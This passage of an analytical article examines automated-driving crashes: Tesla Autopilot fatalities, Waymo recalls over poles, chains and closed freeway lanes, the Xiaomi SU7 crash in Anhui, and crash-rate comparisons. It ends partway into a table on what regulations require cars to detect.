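The cause of the crash is not known. The published information doesn't show whether the system or the driver steered the car off the road, or whether something else made the driver lose control. It also doesn't show whether the cameras detected the edge of the road, or what condition the lane markings were in. Makers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car at 105 km/h covers nearly 900 m in that time, so the driver could have taken over well before the car left the road.

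A Tesla ran into a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that, according to federal investigators, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

Other fatal crashes raise the same questions as the one in New Jersey. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* describes a Model Y that left a Missouri motorway at 73 mph (117 km/h) in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Electrek's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* covers a car that left an Alabama highway in December 2025 and hit two trees. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further cases, for which the federal records are again redacted.

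Electrek also analysed all of Tesla's reports to NHTSA. In the crashes for which Tesla discloses the car's movement beforehand, the most common movement was leaving the lane or the road. This suggests that road edges deserve more attention, but it is weak evidence that the software causes such crashes. Drivers who fall asleep or look at a phone also run off the road, and the count doesn't account for the distance driven with the system on and leaves out crashes whose details Tesla withholds. Electrek notes that the system being on during a crash doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

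To find the cause of the New Jersey crash, investigators would need to know which lines and edges the software had detected, whether the system or the driver was steering, and exactly when the system switched off. They would also need photographs of the road markings taken soon after the crash, before anyone repainted them.

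## Waymo's collisions with poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix, Arizona, partly because its stored map lacked a road edge. The empty car was pulling over in an alley to pick up a passenger when its front hit the pole at 8 mph (13 km/h). According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2024), the weather was clear and the alley was within the car's operational design domain. Nobody was hurt, but the car had to be towed.

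The alley had no kerb. The poles stood level with the road, with yellow striping on the ground, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. Lidar and cameras should easily detect something as tall and solid as a utility pole. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as in earlier examples, a car travelling at 8 mph needs less than 3 m to stop. The failure therefore almost certainly occurred after sensing.

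### Four conditions for hitting a pole

Waymo filed a safety recall for 672 vehicles on 10 June 2024. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that all had to be met before a car could hit a pole.

| Condition | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|
| The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface | The car would have stayed on its own side of the edge |
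| The perception software gave the pole a low damage score | The car would have treated the pole as an obstacle |
| The pole was in the car's intended path | The car would have driven past it |
| There was nothing near the pole that the car would avoid | The car would have steered around, say, a rubbish bin and missed the pole as well |

An alley like this one makes several of the four conditions likely at once. If the poles stand on the road surface and the map has no edge around them, the first condition holds at every pole. A car driving down the middle of the alley still won't hit them, and a pole is in its path only when it pulls over.

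### How a damage score works

A damage score is an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the car can drive over or through harmless things, such as plastic bags and twigs, without braking.

Waymo does not explain in the filing how it calculates or uses the score, but a simple example shows how a wrong value can cause a crash. Suppose each object has a score s between 0 and 1, and the planner adds a penalty of 100·s to any path that touches the object. Stopping short of the pickup point adds a penalty of 5. The planner chooses the option with the lowest total penalty.

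A plastic bag with a score of 0.01 adds 1 to the path's penalty, so the car drives over it. A pole with a score of 0.9 adds 90, so the car stops before reaching it. If the software wrongly gives the pole a score of 0.02, the path into the pole has a penalty of only 2 and becomes the best option. The car would then hit the pole even if its sensors had measured the pole's position to the centimetre.

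If the planner treats hard road edges as fixed limits, as described in the previous section, the score of an object behind an edge doesn't matter. In Phoenix, a hard road edge in the map would have prevented the collision even though the software scored the object wrongly.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thinks the software correctly classified the object as a utility pole. He speculates that somebody had wrongly marked the whole category as acceptable to hit. In that case the error would have applied to every utility pole, and only the other three conditions kept Waymo's cars from hitting more of them. If the software instead estimates a score for each object from its appearance, it might have misjudged only some poles. Waymo did not state a cause in the filing.

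### The remedies and the question of testing

Waymo updated the software in all the affected cars between 29 May and 3 June to improve their response to poles and similar permanent objects. The Robot Report describes this update as correcting the low damage score. Waymo also mapped hard road edges between such objects and the drivable surface, and every car was using the new map by 6 June. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had finished the repair before it filed the safety recall.

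Koopman sees no mapping error, because the surface of the alley was drivable. He considers the map change only a workaround, since he thinks the software should avoid a pole wherever it stands. Waymo disagrees in part. It told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue", and wrote in the filing that the update would ensure that the map met its specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not.

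Koopman's argument is still stronger on the most important point, because a car that needs a map to avoid a visible pole is at risk whenever somebody puts up a new one. The edges added to the map are a useful second safeguard in case the software misjudges a pole again.

Koopman also asks how a low damage score for a utility pole got through design reviews, simulation and road testing. The error may have gone unnoticed partly because of the map. If nearly every pole in a test area stands behind a mapped edge, cars can pass thousands of poles without revealing that the score is wrong. Engineers could look for such errors by deleting the edges from the map in simulation, or by searching their recordings for large, solid objects with low scores.

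Koopman concludes that tests must cover every kind of manoeuvre, including pulling over. Reversing is another such manoeuvre, and in June 2026 a Waymo backed into a pole in a Phoenix car park at 1 mph, as the company reported to NHTSA (2026). That car may have failed for a different reason, because it was relying on its view to the rear.

### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

NHTSA had opened an investigation of Waymo eight days before the Phoenix collision, after 22 reports of unexpected driving. *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA's letter to Waymo of 23 May, lists 31 incidents, the last of which is the collision with the utility pole. NHTSA wrote that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each incident.

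Seven of the incidents were collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more. The 16 collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody. On 12 May 2025 Waymo filed a safety recall for 1,212 vehicles over chains, gates and similar barriers (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The remedy was software that Waymo had released on 7 November 2024 and installed in the whole fleet by 26 December. The company says it had been working on the problem before the investigation began.

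Waymo attributes the 16 collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, but doesn't say how many had each cause. Its recall for motorway construction zones, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), similarly covers both recognition failures and wrong priorities.

### Why a chain is hard to detect

Suppose a chain 1 cm thick hangs across an entrance 20 m ahead. The camera used in the debris examples would show it as a line 1 pixel thick. Lidar beams separated by 0.1° are 3.5 cm apart at that distance, so most pass above or below the chain. Because the chain sags, a few beams will hit it at different places along its length, producing separate points in mid-air that software may discard as rain or dust.

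Occupancy prediction, which should not need a category for the chain, can also fail. If the software divides space into volumes 20 cm high, about six beams enter each volume at 20 m. Say one beam hits the chain and the other five pass through. In the earlier example, each hit multiplied the odds that a volume is occupied by four. If each beam that passes through halves the odds, one scan changes them by a factor of

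4 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/8

With every scan, the software raises its estimate of the probability that the space is empty. Most of the space is empty, but the car can't drive through it. Designers can give hits more weight, but rain and dust then cause more false alarms.

A camera records ordinary tarmac on both sides of a chain across an entrance, so a network that identifies drivable space may mark the whole entrance as open. Radar gets only a weak echo from a thin, stationary chain, which its software may ignore. A map may not show the chain because the owner put it up after the survey.

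A chain is much easier to detect close up. At 5 m the lidar beams are less than 1 cm apart and the chain is 4 pixels thick in the camera image. One of the cars on NHTSA's list hit a hanging chain at 4 mph (6 km/h) in a Santa Monica car park (Waymo's report to NHTSA, 2024), and another hit one at 2 mph in Tempe (Waymo's report to NHTSA, 2023). At 4 mph a car can stop in little more than 1 m. The software is therefore more likely to be at fault than the sensors, because the cars probably had time to sense the chains and stop, unless the chains were too close to the bumper for the sensors to cover.

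A car that detects a chain must also recognize what it is. A thin object hanging in the air could be a strip of tape or a twig, and the car would continue if it gave the object a low damage score. A chain also marks the entrance as closed. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA counts gates and chains as traffic control devices when people use them to control traffic on private property. A car should therefore stay out even if it could push past the chain without damage.

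With gates, the car must also predict movement. In November 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a closed gate and then crept forward, and the gate swung open towards the car and hit it, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025). The car had clearly detected the gate, but it also needed to predict which way the gate would swing and wait far enough back. In June 2026 another Waymo followed an SUV into a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona, and kept moving as the barrier arms came down, as Waymo reported to NHTSA (2026).

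### Chains after the software update

Waymo says that its November 2024 software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. But the company reported at least six more collisions with chains between April and September 2025, after every car had the new version. All six happened in car parks or at their entrances, at speeds of 2 to 8 mph. Waymo's reports to NHTSA (2025) describe a car in Tempe that hit a metal chain at 2 mph and damaged the pole that held it, and a car in Austin that hit a hanging chain at 8 mph in clear weather.

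These collisions don't disprove Waymo's statement, because its cars drove much farther in 2025 than in earlier years. Measuring the update's effect would require knowing how many times the cars encountered a chain before and after the update, and in what share of those encounters they hit it.

The count is probably also incomplete. A Waymo hit a chain across a car park entrance in Phoenix in April 2025, but the company told NHTSA that it learned of the damage only on 26 June, at least eight weeks later. Light impacts with objects, like those with small animals, may go unnoticed until an owner reports the damage.

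Thin objects are more dangerous on faster roads. In August 2025, a Waymo travelling at 29 mph (47 km/h) in evening rain in Phoenix hit a fallen utility line hanging in its lane, according to the company's report to NHTSA. Braking at 5 m/s² on the wet road, the car needed about 23 m to stop. At that distance, a cable 2 cm thick would span less than 2 pixels in the camera image, and a human driver might well have missed it too.

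### The posts in Austin

In August 2026 a regular user of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin posted a recording of a Model Y turning right at a large junction where posts closed off the inside corner to protect pedestrians. The car drove into the closed area, stopped for several seconds, then tried to squeeze between two of the posts and hit both. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* notes that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, so a stored map could easily have included them.

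In Phoenix, the Waymo drove into a pole without treating it as an obstacle. The Tesla's pause suggests that its software had detected something in the way, or at least could not find a clear path. The software may then have classified the posts as harmless or miscalculated the gap between them, or a remote employee may have told the car to continue. The recording doesn't show which.

Entering the closed corner was a more serious mistake than hitting the posts, because the posts are there to keep vehicles away from people on foot. If the posts were flexible, driving through them slowly may have done little damage to the car, and a score based only on that damage would not reflect the danger to pedestrians.

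### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo says in the 2025 filing that it discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of automated vehicles, but it doesn't give either side's position. The general argument is that a regulator should judge a driverless car by how much harm it causes per mile, compared with human drivers. By that standard, 16 low-speed collisions that injured nobody would count for little compared with the injuries human drivers cause every day.

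Waymo publishes data to support the comparison. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and includes injuries to people outside its cars. Single-vehicle injury crashes are the most relevant to fixed objects because they include collisions with poles and barriers. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 72.

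To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police records of crashes in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its own cars drive most.

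Finally, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction is uncertain, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

The comparison also doesn't cover freeways or snow, or adjust for the time of day. Waymo has not driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller.

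The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's record independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

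Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. About half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries but can't explain the whole difference. Waymo's data also show 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so nobody outside Tesla can calculate whether Tesla's Austin taxis crash more or less often than human drivers.

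### A good average and a specific defect

Neither comparison helps much in judging how Waymo's cars handle chains. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone, so they aren't in Waymo's injury figures. Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes in car parks and on other private property, because police records usually omit them, and didn't count being hit by a parking gate arm as a crash. In the crashes the study counted, Waymo's cars hit one fixed object where human drivers would have hit six or seven, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

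Minor collisions are also harder to find in Waymo's published results than they used to be. In September 2025 Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of police-reported crashes, which covers less serious collisions, although anyone can still download the data. It explained that California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which is a real problem for the comparison. Insurance claims are a partial substitute, and Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

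The 16 collisions don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Even if each one had injured somebody, adding them to the 14 injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted over about 50 million miles would give a rate of 0.60 injury crashes per million miles, still 60% below the human rate of 1.49.

The same calculation shows why a good average doesn't justify leaving a defect unfixed. The average would look good even if the cars had injured 16 people in collisions that a competent driver would have avoided. When NHTSA decides whether Waymo should fix its software, the useful comparison is between cars with the fault and the same cars without it. If an update prevents collisions with few drawbacks, the number of crashes human drivers have doesn't matter to that decision.

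Unlike a human mistake, a software fault also affects every car that shares the software. All 672 vehicles in the first safety recall had the defect. Such a fault may cause few crashes while the fleet drives mainly on streets with kerbs and complete maps, then many more when the company expands into a city full of alleys. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, and that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless car safe. Waymo likewise says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it assesses separately before releasing new software.

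Regulators could delay a technology that prevents injuries if they demand that it never make an odd mistake. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a reason to keep the cars on the road during a repair, as happened here. Both remedies were software or map updates that Waymo had installed before it filed the safety recalls.

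NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the two safety recalls and its own analysis of the data (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). It had found 367 reports of unexpected behaviour, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

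## Road works: the Xiaomi crash of 2025 and Waymo's closed freeway lanes of 2026

Road works can close a whole motorway lane or send traffic onto the other side of the road. Workers do this with cones, signs and barriers that may stand there for only a few hours. The old lane lines often stay on the tarmac, and a stored map still shows the lane as open.

### Paint and map wrong together

A driving system normally treats a match between the painted lines and the map as evidence that both are right. If each were wrong on 1% of the road, for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong on only 0.01% of it. But road works make both wrong for the same reason, because both still show the old layout. If works with outdated lines covered 0.5% of the road, both would be wrong about fifty times as often, and comparing them would not reveal the error because they would still match.

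The car then has to rely on the temporary objects. According to Fox News, it has to identify what counts as a lane, barrier or sign when the map no longer matches the road. Even human drivers get confused when a familiar ramp is suddenly blocked.

A concrete barrier is a hard road edge that a car can treat like any other wall. A car can knock over a cone with little damage, and a row of cones is mostly empty space, but the row marks the lane behind it as closed, and people may be working there.

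### The crash in Anhui

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three college students died, according to Seed Daily (2025). The SU7 was the first car from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a driver-assistance system that manages speed, lane changes and ramps on motorways.

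Global Times reports, citing Xiaomi, that construction barriers had closed the car's original lane and diverted traffic to the opposite side. Shine's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces the log of the journey that Xiaomi published.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver switches on NOA at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
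| 22:44:24 | Car warns "Obstacle ahead" and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steers 22° left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering is 1° right and the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call starts |

Xiaomi estimates that the car was still travelling at 97 km/h when it hit the barrier, as Jiemian reports.

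The log puts the warning two to four seconds before the impact. If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h (32.2 to 26.9 m/s), the distance it covered in a time t was

d = t × (32.2 + 26.9) / 2 = 29.6 m/s × t

That gives 59 m for two seconds and 118 m for four. Xiaomi rounded the times to whole seconds, so the true interval could be up to a second shorter or longer.

The next table compares hard braking by the car and by a driver, using the same assumptions as before (deceleration of 7 m/s², and a reaction time of 0.5 s for the car and 1.5 s for the driver).

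| Time from warning to impact | Distance | Impact speed if the car brakes hard | Impact speed if the driver brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | 75 km/h | 107 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | 17 km/h | 78 km/h |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops in time | 27 km/h |

With at least three seconds' warning, the car could therefore have avoided most or all of the impact by braking hard itself. Two seconds was too late for either the car or the driver to prevent a serious crash.

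The driver responded within about a second, faster than the table assumes. But the car slowed by only 19 km/h, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 m/s². The brake pedal position of 38% suggests that the driver braked less hard than they could have, as people surprised by a hazard often do, although pedal position doesn't directly measure braking force.

The driver also had to work out where the road went. The driver first steered left, toward the opposite carriageway (traffic in China drives on the right), and may have been trying to follow the diversion. Moving one lane (3.6 m) sideways takes about 2.2 seconds if sideways acceleration stays within a comfortable limit of 3 m/s², or 3.2 seconds with a one-second reaction. The driver had enough time for that only if the warning came close to four seconds before the barrier and the space to the left was open.

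News reports differ on how the handover happened. Seed Daily says the car handed control to the driver, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* says the driver took over within a second of the warning. The log supports KrASIA's account. NOA had begun to slow the car, and Xiaomi's summary doesn't show how hard it would have braked if the driver had not taken over.

Fortune (2025) reports that the car issued the earlier alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. But the last of these came more than seven minutes before the crash, and the quick response at 22:44:25 suggests that the driver was not deeply distracted by then. Jiemian adds that the driver was not the car's registered owner, so the driver may have had less experience of what NOA could and couldn't handle.

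### A late warning, and braking with exceptions

Xiaomi's summary includes no warning about the road works themselves. The first hazard it lists is an obstacle at most a few seconds ahead, when the car was still travelling at 116 km/h. If the system had recognised the closure from signs or barriers 500 m before the concrete, the driver would have had more than 15 seconds to react. An attentive driver might also have noticed such signs before the car did, but it is for investigators to determine whether they were visible enough in the dark.

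The late detection is not very surprising. Zhao (2025) notes in *Fatal car crash in Anhui raises public concern* that the car was the standard edition. Unlike the more expensive versions, it has no lidar and relies on cameras and radar, which can both miss an unlit, stationary barrier.

Automatic emergency braking is supposed to be the last safeguard. After the crash, Xiaomi reportedly said that the standard edition's system did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. The reported list doesn't include concrete barriers, so it is unclear from the list whether the system should have responded in Anhui. NOA evidently reacted to something, but it is a separate function and may cover different objects.

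Still, if the reports are right, the car's emergency braking ignores the cones and water-filled barriers that workers use to close a lane. These normally stand in front of the danger, so the car could drive through the whole temporary boundary before it reached anything the function covers. Such exclusions are probably meant to avoid false alarms, because a system that reacted to cones would brake hard for one at the edge of a lane far more often than for one in the middle.

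In early April 2025, Jiemian reported that the authorities in Tongling, the city where the crash happened, had set up a special investigation team and that the case was still open. The above account of the last seconds therefore relies on data that Xiaomi selected and published, and an official reconstruction could change it. According to Global Times, relatives of the victims told Chinese media that the doors had locked on impact before the battery burned. If so, this could have affected whether the three survived, but it doesn't explain why the car hit the barrier. China has since tightened its rules for driver-assistance systems, which the next section covers.

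### Waymo's cars enter closed freeways

In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Within a year, its cars had driven into closed ramps or lanes at least 24 times.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
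| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, then filed a safety recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped freeway rides and filed a second safety recall |

The first two rows come from Waymo's June recall filing, which NHTSA published. The filing covers 3,871 vehicles, every car in the fleet that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In May, Waymo decided to restrict freeway driving after considering "these and other events", so there may have been more than 13 events by then.

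The cause, according to Waymo's filing, was that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo doesn't say how many of the Bay Area cars made each mistake. For Phoenix, it mentions only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

The Phoenix closures were planned in advance. A car that fails to read a temporary sign could still avoid the ramp if Waymo had added the closure to its map that morning. Waymo later made operational changes of this kind. Such changes can't cover a closure that workers start early or extend by 200 m during the night.

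Five of the Phoenix entries happened on 19 April, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on 18 May. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misjudges a closure, the next is likely to do the same. The company can help prevent repeats by warning the rest of the fleet, but only if it detects the first error quickly.

### Did the cars detect the cones?

These sensors can easily detect a cone. A 70 cm cone 100 m away would be 14 pixels high in an image from the camera used for the debris examples, and about four lidar beams would hit it.

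The way the Bay Area cars drove is further evidence. They went between the cones, and a car that hadn't detected them would probably have hit one. Suppose the cones stood 30 m apart and a car took 1.6 seconds to move 2 m sideways, about its own width. At 36 km/h it would cover 16 m in that time. Adding its own length of 5 m, it would block about 21 m of the row while crossing, so a car that ignored the cones would hit one about 70% of the time. The chance that seven such cars all got through would be

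0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,600. At higher speeds a blind crossing would be even less likely to succeed.

This argument is rough, because the cones may have stood farther apart, some of the cars may have used the same wide gap, and Waymo might not count a toppled cone as a collision. But it leads to the same conclusion as Waymo's explanation, since a car can't give a closure too little priority unless it has detected some part of it. The Bay Area cars probably detected the cones as objects but didn't treat the row as a boundary.

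In Phoenix the cars may simply have failed to recognise the signs. A sign that closes a ramp for one night is much rarer in training data than a speed limit sign. Even a car that reads the words correctly has to work out which ramp they refer to.

### Turning a row of cones into a boundary

Occupancy prediction and drivable-space networks don't solve this problem. The tarmac between two cones is empty and drivable, so the software has to add a boundary there that no sensor measures.

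A simple method is to join neighbouring cones with a line if the gap between them is below some limit, and then treat the line as a hard road edge. With cones 30 m apart and a limit of 45 m, a complete row becomes a closed wall. But if the software misses one cone in the middle of the row, the gap grows to 60 m and the wall has an opening. If it detects each cone 95% of the time, independently, the chance of missing at least one of the eight inner cones in a row of ten is

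1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

Software can miss far fewer cones by remembering those it detected a moment earlier. It could also raise the maximum gap it allows between cones in a line to 70 m, so that one missing cone no longer matters. But then it could treat an open lane as closed because of two unrelated cones 60 m apart, such as one beside a pothole and another forgotten on the hard shoulder.

The software therefore has to work with a probability that the lane is closed, and the planner has to weigh it against everything else. Suppose entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 40, and braking hard behind a queue of stopped cars carries a penalty of 20. If the software puts the probability of a closure at 30%, the expected penalty for the closed lane is

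0.3 × 40 = 12

which is less than 20, so the car steers between the cones to avoid the queue. Waymo has not published its planner's values, but a calculation of this sort would fit its phrase about inappropriately prioritising other hazards. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the pole collision, also suspects that the cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic (Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*).

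Waymo passenger Elliot Slade told reporters that his car "started freaking out" as it approached the point where the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). His description is consistent with a planner failing to settle on one of several bad options, but it is only a passenger's impression.

Engineers can change either number in the calculation. Better recognition would raise the probability of a closure from 30% to, say, 90%, and the expected penalty to 36. Or they could raise the penalty for entering a closed lane from 40 to 400, so that the car stays out if there is more than a 5% chance of a closure. But the car would then also brake hard on a freeway, with traffic close behind, for a few stray cones that have only a 10% chance of marking a closure.

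Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may already be inside one. This matters because a closed lane looks open from inside, with intact lines, no traffic ahead and a map that shows an ordinary lane. At 105 km/h, a car that detects a worker 30 m ahead would hit the person at about 91 km/h, while at 40 km/h it needs 14 m to stop.

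### Fixes that did not hold

Waymo told Reuters in June that it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). Its safety recall filing of 17 June listed no finished remedy. According to NHTSA's amended version of 2 July, Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

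Waymo had resumed driving in April after a first set of measures, but seven of its cars entered a closed freeway a month later. Koopman, who was already sceptical, counts this as the company's third failed quick fix, after its attempts to stop cars from entering floodwater and passing stopped school buses. Koopman concludes more generally that restricting where cars go is hard in practice, because nobody can track every hazard in real time.

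Koopman also thinks that Waymo should have investigated thoroughly after the first entry on 11 April. That may be too much to expect, since one odd event among thousands of trips is easy to misread, and the company's safety committee did meet the day after the next five entries. The point about validation is stronger, and later events supported it. Eight more entries followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three cars entered coned-off lanes within days, as Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

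The June update did not remove the defect, but it may have helped. The later entries came from a larger fleet, and the published accounts list none between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October.

Koopman asks, but does not establish, whether the trouble is a side effect of a switch to end-to-end machine learning. Correcting one behavior without changing others is harder in an end-to-end network, but a conventional planner with badly chosen penalties could make the same mistake.

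### California's ban and the November recall

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). A DMV spokesperson said the latest entries came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

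In one of the two events the DMV named, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, while Waymo's filing describes three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. The published accounts don't show whether these are the same three cars.

The other event involved police cars rather than cones. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 with a rolling roadblock, known as a traffic break, when a Waymo tried to pass them. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder, according to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).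 It must have detected the police cars, since it was steering around them, but it seems to have treated them as slow traffic, just as the Bay Area cars treated the cones as separate objects.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets and filed a second safety recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers takes that to be the whole fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Before they can return to freeways in California, the state's DMV wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has set no date for their return.

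Such evidence takes a lot of driving. If a car wrongly entered one closure in 1,000, it would still have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 closures without entering any. That chance would fall to 5% after about 3,000 closures. Waymo can add simulated closures and replay its recordings, and it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But the June and November updates presumably passed Waymo's tests too.

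On the same day, Waymo filed another recall that concerns temporary instructions from people. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which something briefly hid the officer whose directions a Waymo was following. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the error resembles the one that may have killed KitKat, the cat under the taxi. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

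### No collisions, so far

Waymo says the closed-lane events in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports the same for the 13 entries in the spring.

That is a real difference from Anhui, but 24 entries are too few to show that such entries are safe. If one in ten led to a collision, the chance of 24 without any would still be

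0.9²⁴ = 8%

The 24 entries are also weaker evidence than 24 separate cases would be, because several cars drove into the same works on the same day. Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it doesn't measure how its cars handle freeway works.

The DMV's term "imminent hazard" fits the episodes even though nobody was hurt, because workers in a closed lane rely on the closure for protection and may have their backs to the traffic. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, but that is hard to accept after two safety recalls for nearly the same behaviour within six months.

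### A driver with seconds, and a car without a driver

In Anhui, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. As a Level 2 system, it could leave the rest to the driver, who had two to four seconds to understand an unfamiliar road layout and act. The driver could do little in that time, but might have been able to do much more with an earlier warning.

The Waymo cars had no driver to warn, and their passengers could see the cones but couldn't steer. Wilkins describes a couple whose taxi sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. A human at the wheel would have been far more useful there than in Anhui, because the mistake lasted much longer than a few seconds and any attentive driver would have noticed it.

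Waymo uses remote assistance instead, which its June remedy made more available to cars that enter a construction zone. An employee looking through the cameras should recognise a closed lane at once, but if an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 105 km/h travels 290 m in the meantime. Remote assistance can guide a car out of the works once it has slowed down or stopped, but it can't prevent a collision with something 50 m ahead.

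Waymo's cars have no driver to take over at road works, and the company can't know about every closure in advance, so it has taken them off all freeways for now.

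## What regulations and safety tests require a car to detect

General rules for new cars commonly require a car to detect other vehicles and pedestrians, and some add cyclists. For animals, fallen cargo and kerbs, most either require nothing or impose only a general duty to drive safely. Few are as specific about unusual hazards as California's conditions for Waymo's return to the state's freeways.

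| Rule or rating | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Animals and debris | Barriers and kerbs | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
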